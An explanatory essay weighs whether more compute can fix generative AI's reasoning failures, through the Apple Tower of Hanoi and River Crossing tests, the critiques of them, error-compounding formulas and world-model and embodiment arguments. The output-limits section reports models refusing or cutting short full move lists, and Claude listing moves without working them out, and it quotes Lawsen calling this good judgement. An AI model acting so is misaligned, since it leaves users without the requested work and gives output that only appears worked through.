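# Can more computing power fix the reasoning failures of generative AI? The puzzle evidence and the arguments from world models and embodiment

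## The argument that more compute will not fix reasoning

Generative AI, best known through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. Developers have improved these systems largely by scaling, which means building bigger models and using more data and computing power. Some researchers argue that scaling will not stop these systems from sometimes failing at reasoning that looks easy, especially when a task takes many steps in a row. A few go further and argue that the systems lack an internal model of how the world works, or a body to act in it with.

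### Language models, tokens and compute

A language model is a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers) that has learned to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, developers run enormous amounts of writing through the model and repeatedly adjust the numbers to improve its predictions. To answer a question, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text, and predicts the next one from everything written so far. On a long task, a wrong token therefore stays in the text on which all the later ones depend.

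A chain of thought is the series of reasoning steps a model writes before its answer. Users found that models often did better when asked to go step by step, and developers then built this into the models. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, usually through reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts many problems, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was an early example of a reasoning model. Some papers call these models "large reasoning models", or LRMs.

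Compute is the amount of calculation used to train and run a model. Running a model takes more compute when, for instance, it writes a longer chain of thought. The critics of scaling mean compute for both training and use.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Much of the dispute concerns a puzzle that the French mathematician Édouard Lucas presented in 1883. It has three pegs and a number of disks of different sizes, which start stacked on one peg from the largest at the bottom to the smallest at the top. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, taking one disk at a time from the top of a stack and never placing it on a smaller one.

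The solution is recursive, meaning that the method for a big pile uses the same method on a smaller one. Call the pegs A, B and C, and suppose that N disks must go from A to C. Move the top N−1 disks out of the way to B, move the largest disk to C, then move the N−1 disks from B onto it. Shifting the N−1 disks is itself a Tower of Hanoi, one size smaller, so the same three steps apply to it, and so on down to a single disk, which simply moves. For three disks the full solution is:

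1. Small disk from A to C.
2. Middle disk from A to B.
3. Small disk from C to B.
4. Large disk from A to C.
5. Small disk from B to A.
6. Middle disk from B to C.
7. Small disk from A to C.

Moves 1 to 3 put the two smaller disks on B, move 4 shifts the largest, and moves 5 to 7 bring the smaller two back on top.

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. The largest disk has to move at least once, and it can do so only when all the others are on the spare peg, so the player must move the N−1 smaller disks before it moves and again afterwards. The smallest number of moves, T(N), is therefore 2T(N−1) + 1, with T(1) = 1. Seven disks take 127 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and twenty take more than a million.

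The method fits in three lines, but the written-out answer doubles in length with every added disk. Each move is easy, because at every odd-numbered step the smallest disk goes one peg further round a fixed circle, and at every even-numbered step only one legal move leaves the smallest disk in place. The puzzle is therefore a good test of execution, meaning carrying out a known method without mistakes. It is a much poorer test of planning, meaning finding a method, because the method has been in textbooks and on websites for decades.

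### Marcus's case against scaling

The best-known statement of the critique came in June 2025 from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University. His *A knockout blow for LLMs?* (large language models) discussed a new paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper reported that the accuracy of reasoning models fell to near zero once the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles passed a certain size.

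Marcus wrote that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had solved this problem with AI in 1957, and that first-semester students solve it routinely. If a "billion dollar AI system" cannot, he saw only a "truly remote" chance that such models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI as capable as people across nearly all intellectual work. His explanation, which he has argued for since 1998, is that neural networks generalise well to cases that resemble their training examples and tend to break down on cases that do not.

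A student's program solves the puzzle at any size because the student has put the method into it and the computer repeats that method without error, whereas the models in the Apple tests had to write out each move as text. Marcus would not call the comparison unfair, since his complaint is that a language model is no substitute for a conventional algorithm. He acknowledges that plenty of people get eight disks wrong, but answers that people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations reliably, and that an AGI that makes the same arithmetic mistakes we do is not worth having. That is a fair demand to make of a product, but it does little to show that the models cannot reason, since people who get eight disks wrong can still reason.

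He argues that reasoning models were themselves the industry's attempt to get scaling going again. When gains from pretraining alone began to disappoint, he recalls, Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, suggested that compute used while a model runs might follow scaling laws of its own. Yet the newer reasoning models, "even having scaled beyond o1", still failed on the Tower of Hanoi. This is thin evidence about scaling. It shows that several models from early 2025 had a breaking point, but not how far that point had moved as compute grew.

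A few days later, Marcus gave a fuller answer in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. To the objection that bigger models might do better, he replied, "True, and this is always the case." He added that nobody can know in advance which model is big enough for which problem. A model that handles six disks seems to have mastered the puzzle and then fails at eight, so users have to test everything, all the time. He ended by writing that "scaling is not the answer", but his argument supports only the narrower claim that scaling does not guarantee success. That claim is compatible with each new generation of models solving larger puzzles than the last.

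Marcus has since expressed this doubt more generally. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes an October 2025 talk in which he called scaling laws "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", the long-running trend towards more transistors on a chip. Such a trend can stop, and whether this one has must be measured.

In November 2026, after the Apple tests, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's model Claude. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called this "truly, genuinely amazing". He added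 that Alpöge had guided the work for months, that current AI could not have done it alone, and that AGI had not arrived. Length alone no longer looks like a barrier, but a proof checker rejects wrong steps as they come, while a model writing out Hanoi moves unaided has no such check.

### The survey of reasoning failures

Marcus argues polemically from one striking example. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of several hundred studies, makes a broader and more sober case. It distinguishes "fundamental" failures, which come from the way developers build and train these models and therefore appear across many kinds of task, from limitations confined to one field, such as social reasoning, and from robustness problems, where a model gives the right answer until somebody rewords the question.

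One very simple test asks a model to mark any letter in a string that matches the one two places earlier. Given Z, X, Z, Q, X, models marked the Q instead of the second Z. Failures of composition are closer to the Tower of Hanoi. A model can answer each of two questions and still fail a problem that combines them. Song and colleagues trace this to a lack of "holistic planning and in-depth thinking", and they note that writing out a chain of thought helps.

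The survey by Song and colleagues makes a narrower claim about scaling than press coverage suggests. The only failure it says scaling alone cannot fix is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned from its training text that A is B often cannot tell you that B is A. The argument comes from a 2024 paper by Golovneva and others and rests on Zipf's law, which holds that a few words and names fill most of any text while the great majority are rare. However much text developers collect, many facts will appear in it only once or twice, and so perhaps in only one order. BERT, an older model that learns by filling gaps using the words on both sides, does not have the problem. This is good evidence that the reversal curse comes from the direction of training and not from lack of size, but it is not evidence about puzzles.

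Peiyang Song, the first author, made the general claim in an email to a journalist for Live Science's *Not how you build a digital mind*. "Scaling alone is unlikely to resolve all reasoning failures", he wrote, adding that human-level reasoning may require, among other things, new architectures, "stronger world models" and "embodied interaction". The claim is cautious, since it allows that scaling might resolve some failures. Song also said that neural networks are clearly part of the route to AGI.

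The evidence also has a gap, which the paper notes in an appendix: most of the evaluations it collected tested ordinary language models. The paper calls for new studies of whether longer reasoning at the time of use removes the known failures. One would need to know this before saying that more compute will not help.

The survey ties some failures, mostly in physical tasks, to the lack of a world model or a body. Language models that plan for robots propose impossible actions, which the survey attributes partly to the absence of a robust "internal world model". It says that people learn about weight, softness and balance by handling things, whereas a language model has only descriptions. It also cites other researchers' broader view that working memory and self-control in humans grow out of bodily action in the world. Applying any of this to the Tower of Hanoi requires a further argument,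 because the puzzle's rules fit in a short paragraph and people can follow them without ever having lifted a disk.

### Five premises

Put together, the critique is a chain of five claims:

1. Language models, reasoning models included, fail at simple puzzles once the solution gets long.
2. The failures show that general reasoning is missing. They are not slips in a long piece of copying-out, and they do not come from the way the researchers set up the test.
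3. More compute, in training or in use, does not remove them.
4. What is missing is a world model: an internal representation of a situation and of how actions change it, which a system can use to predict and plan.
5. A system can acquire such a world model only through a body that senses and acts.

These claims are only loosely connected. Someone may accept that models fail at eight disks but attribute the failure to a slip on, say, move 140 of 255, in which case the remedy is error-checking and better notes. Someone else may agree that the models lack something important but expect scaling to supply it. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a survey of the doubters on the AI news site Transformer, concedes that there is "little hard evidence" that scaling will stop working soon. It also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks the field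 has returned to an "age of research", a view that doesn't require any position on world models or bodies.

Even if AI needs a world model, it may not need a body. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, says that scaling language models will not produce human-level AI. He wants systems that learn how the world works by observing it, alongside systems that learn by acting, and Transformer's article treats these as separable approaches. In *Sir Demis Hassabis becomes the latest*, a post on the head of Google DeepMind, Marcus took the limits of statistical models as a reason to build world models and "neurosymbolic" AI, which joins neural networks to explicit rules, logic and code. In an essay quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2025), he proposes building in basic concepts of time, space and causality from the start, which a programmer can do without a robot.

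Two researchers at the University of Southern California, Ma and Narayanan (2026), take the most explicit mixed position in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. Grounding is the connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for. They argue, much as Marcus does, that a program that only manipulates symbols can predict text very well but cannot generalise beyond its training. In their view, an agent must build a world model to understand cause and effect, which requires acting and seeing what its actions change, but the environment it acts in can be digital. Their example is a language model that browses the internet, keeps files as its memory, writes its own tools and tries to earn a set sum of money, with a human helper who only follows its instructions. It would learn from what sold and what did not.

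Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that much here depends on definitions. They count only physical presence in space as embodiment, so by their definition an agent acting on the internet has no body. To the objection that physical intuition needs a body, Ma and Narayanan reply that this may be true, but intelligence does not need physical intuition. That reply will not satisfy anyone who thinks general reasoning includes judging whether a stack of boxes will topple. They also expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, because it is hard to build a simulated world rich and consistent enough to learn from.

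## The Apple puzzle experiments and the objections to them

The critique's first two premises are that reasoning models fail at long, simple puzzles and that this exposes a lack of general reasoning. Both rest largely on the Apple paper that Marcus wrote about. Shojaee and colleagues released it in June 2025, revised it after heavy criticism, and published it later that year at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Every model they tested came out in early 2025 or shortly before, so the results cover that generation, not the systems of late 2026.

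### How the tests worked

Most tests of reasoning use published maths problems, and a model may have been trained on those problems and their answers. Shojaee and colleagues saw a hint of this in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. People scored higher on the 2025 paper than on the 2024 one, but the models scored lower, perhaps because the older questions had more time to enter the training data. Puzzles avoid some of this trouble. Their rules fit into a prompt, a researcher can make them bigger one step at a time, and a simple program can check every move.

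The Tower of Hanoi was one of four puzzles. In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers stand in a row with one empty square between the colours, and must swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a single checker of the other colour. This takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves, or 24 with four checkers a side. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat that holds k people, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Three pairs with a two-seat boat need 11 crossings. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern by moving one top block at a time, and the length of the solution grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks.

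Apple compared models in pairs to show roughly what a long chain of thought adds. One pair was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a long chain of thought. Another was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and DeepSeek-V3, the company's standard model built on the same base. For the conference version, Shojaee and colleagues added a third pair, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. Apple also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort settings and a smaller model trained to imitate R1. The researchers analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator then replayed the moves. The solution did not have to be the shortest, but a single illegal move failed the whole attempt.

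### What happened as the puzzles grew

A thinking model uses far more tokens than its non-thinking version, so comparing accuracy alone favours the thinking model. Shojaee and colleagues therefore gave both the same total number of tokens, which let the non-thinking model make more attempts because its answers were shorter. They scored each model by the chance that at least one attempt succeeded. On small puzzles, the non-thinking models did as well as the thinking ones or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the thinking models did better. On large puzzles, both fell to zero, even with the largest number of tokens tested.

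On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy fell at about seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 still solved 18.2% of its eight-disk attempts, but its accuracy collapsed at nine. The long chain of thought had delayed the failure by about one disk.

The models also wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, up to about the size at which accuracy collapsed. Beyond that size they wrote shorter ones, although they were mostly well below the token limit. The drop in length was sharpest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude. Apple took it as a sign of a fundamental limit on what extra thinking can do.

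Claude's chains of thought were visible, so the researchers could also extract and check each complete solution it tried along the way. With one to four disks, earlier solutions were right more often than later ones, while with five to seven disks, later solutions were right more often. With eight or more disks, almost none were right. In one transcript, Claude solves the two-disk Tower of Hanoi in three moves and then goes over the same solution six more times. Some of this repetition comes from the prompt, because Claude keeps returning to a line describing the goal that looks to it like a typo.

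Two further results did most to persuade people that something was wrong with the models' reasoning. In the first, Apple put the recursive method for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt as pseudocode, and the models still collapsed at roughly the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, because finding a method ought to take more work than following one. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, points out in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025) that the models already knew the method. They had difficulty carrying it out by hand for hundreds of steps, and a copy of the instructions does not help with that.

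Apple responded by repeating the test on Checker Jumping, which models seem to know less well, and again the instructions brought no real gain. But this time the pseudocode described a blind search, which tries every move in turn and backs up at each dead end. Chan notes that the number of steps in guess-and-check on this puzzle grows exponentially with the number of checkers. A model that follows the pseudocode must therefore write far more than the 24 moves in the answer, so the second test is weak evidence about whether models can follow a short procedure.

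The other result concerns where the first wrong move falls. With eight disks, it typically came around move 40 or 50 of the 255. With ten disks, Claude got through about 100 of the 1,023 moves, yet with twelve it went wrong before move 50. Shojaee and colleagues argue that a system applying one method consistently should not fail earlier on the larger puzzle. But random errors would produce some variation of this kind, and Chan's runs suggest another cause. From nine disks up, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task was too long to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed moves without working them out. The position of the first error in such a list is therefore weak evidence of how well the model follows a method when it works through each step.

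### The comment that began as a joke

Many readers learned of the objections through Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short comment that spread widely within days. The first version listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus as lead author. In the second version, Lawsen explains that Opus did most of the writing but that the preprint site does not allow a model as an author.

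Lawsen then revealed that he had intended the comment as "obvious satire". In the account quoted by Kellogg (2025) in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, he wrote that he realised he had "messed up" when a researcher in the field told him that reviewers regularly receive conference submissions of about that quality. The news site The Decoder described the comment as a joke filled with errors. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, was delighted and concluded that Apple's findings still looked "basically correct".

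Lawsen's joke contained a correct argument. Kellogg, in the same thread that reports the satire, says it pointed to real problems in Apple's paper. In the second version, Lawsen corrected his arithmetic and withdrew a calculation that others had shown to be wrong. Apple eventually changed its experiments on two of the points he had raised. It makes sense to judge each objection separately, regardless of who wrote it or whether it was meant seriously.

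### Output limits

Each move in the Hanoi answer is a small bracket with three numbers in it, for the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. Lawsen puts the cost at 10 tokens a move. The sum is then simple:

| Disks | Moves in the shortest solution | Tokens at 10 a move | Share of the 64,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
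| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

Twelve disks is the largest puzzle whose answer fits within the token limit. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), three employees of the drug company Pfizer, reach the same ceiling in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*. They assume 8 tokens a move, so thirteen disks need 65,528 tokens. They add that the models' thinking uses part of the same allowance, some 10,000 to 20,000 tokens on moderately hard puzzles. A twelve-disk answer would just fit even after 20,000 tokens of thinking.

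So no model could have passed the tests above twelve disks, and Apple removed them from the revised paper. Apple defended the rest of its result, and the arithmetic supports it, since an eight-disk answer takes only 4% of the allowance. Khan and colleagues write that the ceiling at thirteen disks corresponds to the point where the models Apple tested failed, but those models failed about five disks earlier. The first version of Lawsen's paper assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would lower the ceiling to six or seven disks and explain the collapse. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen dropped the assumption.

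In the second version, he argues that the models choose to stop early. He cites a transcript, posted by a user on X, in which a model writes that it will stop there to avoid making the answer too long. Chan saw something similar with nine or more disks, and found that the later model Claude Opus 4 often refused to attempt the full list. On this view, the shrinking chain of thought shows good judgement, since a sensible person asked to write out a thousand moves would also look for another way.

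That explains much of what happened at nine disks and above, but not what happened at eight. If a model had cut its list short to save space, the moves it did list would be correct, but Apple's simulator found wrong moves early in the list. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) later described an experiment that asked for only a few moves at a time. The model's chain of thought for each request also shrank once the puzzle passed the size it could handle, and the length of the answer cannot have been the reason.

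### Impossible river crossings

Apple's River Crossing tests mistakenly included puzzles that have no solution. A two-seat boat can take at most three pairs across and a three-seat boat at most five, while a boat with four or more seats can take any number. Apple used a three-seat boat for every test with more than three pairs, so no list of moves could pass the tests with six or more.

Lawsen writes that the models scored zero on these crossings for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems". He gives no transcripts to back this up, and models' claims that a puzzle is unsolvable are unreliable. When Khan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini solvable crossings and did not let it run code, it failed all but the trivial ones and sometimes called them "logically impossible".

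Apple cut the puzzle back to five pairs or fewer, explaining that from six pairs on, the boat needs four seats, which changes the puzzle too much for a fair test of planning. Apple does not say outright in that reply that the old instances had no solution. It argues that the main finding survives because most of the models already failed at three pairs, which take only 11 crossings. Claude almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but typically broke a rule by the fourth crossing with three pairs.

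Apple's own appendix contains striking evidence for its position. The prompt for this puzzle includes a correct solution for two pairs as an example. In a transcript for that case, Claude wrongly flags several legal positions, then accepts a move that leaves one actor with the other's agent, and gives a wrong answer. The solution has only five moves, so output length can't explain the failure. Claude misjudged the rule about who may stand next to whom.

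A stronger model from the same year, however, did not have this problem. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, at the Spanish National Research Council, reused Apple's prompts with small changes and gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only crossings that have a solution, ten times each. The model had little trouble with two-seat crossings, including the three-pair puzzle that the models Apple tested had failed, or with four-seat crossings of as many as 100 pairs. It had the most difficulty with four and five pairs in a three-seat boat.

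The hundred-pair result is less impressive than it sounds. With four seats, two pairs can row over and one pair can row back, repeatedly, and no actor is ever apart from their own agent. Each round trip moves one pair across, so 100 pairs need 197 crossings. The result does show that Gemini could write out nearly 200 correct steps in a row, about as many as a seven- or eight-disk Tower of Hanoi requires, so length alone does not explain its failures. The three-seat puzzles are shorter, but they have no such pattern and only a few valid routes, so a solver has to search.

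Apple guessed that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and that models had seen too few of them. Chan objects that solutions for three pairs are easy to find, on Wikipedia and elsewhere, under the older names "jealous husbands" and "missionaries and cannibals". He also found that models did much better on the three-pair puzzle when he used one of those names instead of actors and agents. Sometimes they gave the right answer after a chain of thought that never reached it, and the most likely explanation is that they had memorized the answer. Chan calls this the best case he can make for Apple's paper. It seems to me stronger evidence than anything in the Hanoi results, because renaming the characters doesn't change the puzzle's logic.

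### The wording of the prompts

Lawsen raises a smaller point about Blocks World. He quotes the prompt as asking for the "minimum sequence of moves", although Apple's simulator accepted any valid solution. A nearly shortest solution is easy to compute, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly as the number of blocks grows. A model that took the prompt literally was therefore working on a harder problem than the one Apple graded. Apple does not address this in its list of replies. The prompts in the revised appendix omit the word "minimum", but in the two-disk Hanoi transcript Claude still refers to being told to find the minimum sequence.

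### Random sampling

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Critics suggested that over a long answer an unlikely wrong token will eventually be drawn, and that the collapse reflects chance more than faulty reasoning.

Apple tested whether randomness caused the failures using DeepSeek-R1, which it could run on its own machines. It set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the model always chose the likeliest token. R1 then failed the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which it had solved 18.2% of the time with random draws, and the four-block Blocks World, which it had solved 44.1% of the time. If anything, randomness had helped slightly. Apple adds that models also fail on short puzzles, such as the 11-move River Crossing and the 24-move Checker Jumping, where there are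 few chances for an unlucky draw to cause an error.

This answers the simplest form of the objection, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. With no randomness, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, and there is only one eight-disk puzzle, so 25 attempts at it amount to about one. A temperature of zero also doesn't make a model accurate, because the most likely token can be wrong, and a small chance of error at each step adds up over 255 steps.

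### Giving the model less to keep track of

To write out a whole solution at once, a model has to track the position of every disk. If that were the main difficulty, giving it the puzzle in pieces should help, and two groups tried this.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, until it finished or made a mistake. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks, so the output limit cannot have been the main obstacle. In a second version, two copies of the model took turns and shared a memory of the moves. The pair did worse, running into trouble with as few as four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth between the same positions without getting closer to the goal.

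Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, had models play the puzzle move by move. They connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1, both without long thinking, to a program that kept track of the disks. On each turn the model chose a move, the program blocked it if it was illegal, and the model then saw the new position and the full history of its moves. They had first asked for complete solutions in one response, with at most eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens. No response reached the limit, but accuracy still collapsed as Apple had reported.

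With the program keeping track of the disks, the models' performance collapsed at a smaller puzzle size than before. The models fell into loops, returning to positions they had already visited and often repeating their earlier move. At eight disks, they did so in about 40% of these returns. Su and colleagues also compared the models' choices with those of a perfect player and of a player who picks legal moves at random. As the puzzle grew, the models' choices became less like either player's. Su and colleagues conclude that the models were following fixed habits rather than solving or exploring the puzzle, and that these habits worked only when they happened to suit the position.

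The loops are hard to excuse because a player who can see the last move can stay on track just by moving the smallest disk around the pegs in the same direction on every other turn. A plausible explanation is that the models did better when they gave the whole solution at once because they were partly reciting solutions from their training text, and they could not rely on this when playing move by move. But the study is small, with one run per condition, two models and one puzzle, and it did not test the reasoning models whose results started the argument on the interactive version.

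### A program instead of a list

The broadest objection is that a model can write a program that solves the puzzle. Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short Lua function that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports "very high accuracy" with answers of under 5,000 tokens, but says he ran too few trials for proper statistics. Chan makes the same point about Python programs, and adds that he would write a script too, because he almost certainly couldn't write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either.

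Apple does not deny that the models can write programs that solve the puzzles, but argues that such programs are well known and probably in the training data, so writing one does not show whether the model understands the problem. Similarly, a student who uses software to solve an integral that was set to be solved by hand misses the purpose of the exam, because the teacher already knows the answer. Shojaee and colleagues also appeal to the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. Finally, they ask how anyone can trust a model to write complex code if it cannot carry out simple steps in order.

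The first of these arguments is sound, but it applies equally to Apple's own test, since the method for the Tower of Hanoi is also in the training data. The Chinese room argument weakens Apple's case further, because the man with the rulebook does the same thing as a model copying out moves according to pseudocode. The worry about complex code is a prediction, and Chan notes that the models of mid-2025, which failed at eight disks, could already complete software tasks that take a person an hour.

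Khan and colleagues ran a more useful test, giving two OpenAI models a Python interpreter and a River Crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a four-seat boat. Both models had solved crossings of up to five pairs by writing a program that searches all the possibilities, but 20 pairs are too many for that. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, devised a shortcut, ran it, and submitted an invalid solution without detecting the error. The reasoning model o4-mini also began with a faulty plan, but it simulated the plan, detected the failure, switched to ferrying couples across together, and checked the result before answering.

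These are single conversations, so they are weak evidence of how often either model succeeds. But they cast doubt on Apple's claim that tests with tools are uninformative about reasoning. The two models had the same interpreter and puzzle, and the one that checked and replaced its plan got the answer. Khan and colleagues propose testing every model both with and without tools. Apple's position is compatible with this, since Shojaee and colleagues accept that tools become informative when no known program solves the problem and the model has to work one out.

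### What remained open

The two sides disagree less about the test than their papers' titles suggest. Apple withdrew the Hanoi puzzles above twelve disks and the river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. Models still failed near eight disks in every revised format that required them to choose each move themselves. Chan, the most careful critic of Apple's paper, grants that models of that time could not write out thousands of moves.

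The remaining disagreement is about what counts as reasoning. Marcus takes the Apple results as another sign that neural networks break down on unfamiliar problems. Chan thinks it is a mistake to treat reasoning as something a system either has or lacks. He argues that people catch a ball without solving equations, that mathematicians work largely by intuition, and that the useful question about learned shortcuts is how far they carry over to new problems. He also distinguishes failing to execute an algorithm by hand from failing to reason in general.

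Chan's argument is more convincing on the Tower of Hanoi, because everyone agrees that the models knew the method. The River Crossing result is harder to dismiss, because there a model has to find a route under constraints. Claude went wrong within a few moves, while a stronger model from the same year solved the same puzzle. That looks like a real weakness in planning, though one that varied a good deal between models. Shojaee and colleagues describe their own puzzles as "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks".

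Little of this bears directly on scaling. Apple varied how many tokens a model could use and found that more tokens did not help once a puzzle was too large, which is evidence about the compute those particular models use when answering. Nobody in the dispute ran the same puzzles on a series of models that differed only in size or training. Su and colleagues present their results as further evidence that "scaling alone is insufficient" for general reasoning, but tests of two models on at most eight disks cannot show that.

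## How small errors add up over long solutions

Chan's explanation of the Hanoi results was that the models knew the method and failed at carrying it out. A little arithmetic shows how far that explanation reaches. Suppose a model gets each move wrong with a small probability r, the same at every move, and never repairs a mistake. It gets the first move right with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and a whole solution of n moves with probability

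accuracy = (1 − r)^n

With r = 0.1%, or one wrong move in a thousand, the Tower of Hanoi comes out like this:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | effectively 0 |

The model in this table is equally reliable on each move at every puzzle size, but a chart of its accuracy against the number of disks would show a collapse. Each added disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of a perfect solution. Squaring barely lowers a probability close to 1, but once the probability has fallen further, a few more disks bring it almost to 0.

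DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% success rate on eight disks in the Apple tests corresponds to a per-move error rate, r, of about 0.7%. The same r would give 43% on seven disks and 3% on nine, and Apple reported a collapse at nine. This is only weak evidence for the formula, since almost any falling curve would match that collapse. Apple's temperature-zero test doesn't count against the formula, because the most likely token can itself be wrong.

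### LeCun's argument against writing one token at a time

Yann LeCun uses the same formula to argue that errors add up in every autoregressive model, meaning one that writes a token at a time. That includes all the systems Apple tested. According to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, his slides for a talk at New York University in September 2025 gave the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct as (1 − e)^n, "assuming independence of errors", where e is the chance that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. The slides called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he was more careful and called independence "a very strong assumption". He wants systems that work out the whole answer in an abstract form before putting it into words.

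LeCun's n counts tokens rather than moves, so the formula's predicted chance of success falls much faster over a solution. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) estimates that this chance halves after roughly 0.69/e tokens, which is about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% and 700 at 0.1%. Reasoning models routinely write 10,000 or 20,000 tokens before they answer. A model would need an error rate of at most about one in 29,000 tokens to have an even chance of writing 20,000 without an error. Either these models are extraordinarily accurate at every token, or some of their errors do no lasting harm.

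Miranda, a researcher at Stanford, accepts the algebra but asks whether its three assumptions hold for real systems: that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that no error is ever repaired. Miranda proposes an alternative process with two states, on track and off track, and some chance at each step of getting back on track. If this process fits real success rates better, then the formula is a poor model of the systems people use.

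A blunt reply to LeCun, posted in 2023 in the discussion under *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* on the forum LessWrong, reads: "LeCun is trivially wrong. Proof: 'inner monologue works'." A model that writes out its reasoning can write down a wrong answer, detect the mistake and correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. One such counterexample refutes the claim that error can only grow.

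Another participant pointed out that this doesn't fully remove the worry. If a model's predictions differ even slightly from real text, its output resembles its training data exponentially less as it gets longer, until the model has no examples of what to do next. The reply was that unusual text can still be correct. The participant partly conceded this, but predicted that grammar should hold up at any length, because the web is full of small grammatical mistakes followed by correct sentences. Models should do worse where "thinking is not done in public", since the training text there has few examples of people recovering from a mistake. Reinforcement learning lets a model practise recovering from its own mistakes, which may be part of the reason reasoning models stay accurate for longer.

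Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack a different assumption, the constant error rate. They credit the inner-monologue point to the writer Gwern and add that tokens are not equally risky. By their reading of earlier studies, only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant parts of the text, while syntax and the surrounding words all but fix the others. Their formula therefore uses two error rates, a larger one for the k "key" tokens and a tiny one for the rest:

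accuracy ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

If k grows much more slowly than n, long texts can stay reliable. This is plausible for an essay, which may depend on a few decisions however long it is. It doesn't help on the Tower of Hanoi, where every move contains a decision, so k grows in step with n and the formula again gives exponential decay. Arbuzov and colleagues call their work a synthesis and have not fitted the formula to data.

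### Handing the model the plan

Measuring execution by itself requires a task that leaves the model nothing to plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a bookkeeping task for this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On every turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The words determine each step, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge required.

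The test used open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69, so its error rate must have risen over successive turns.

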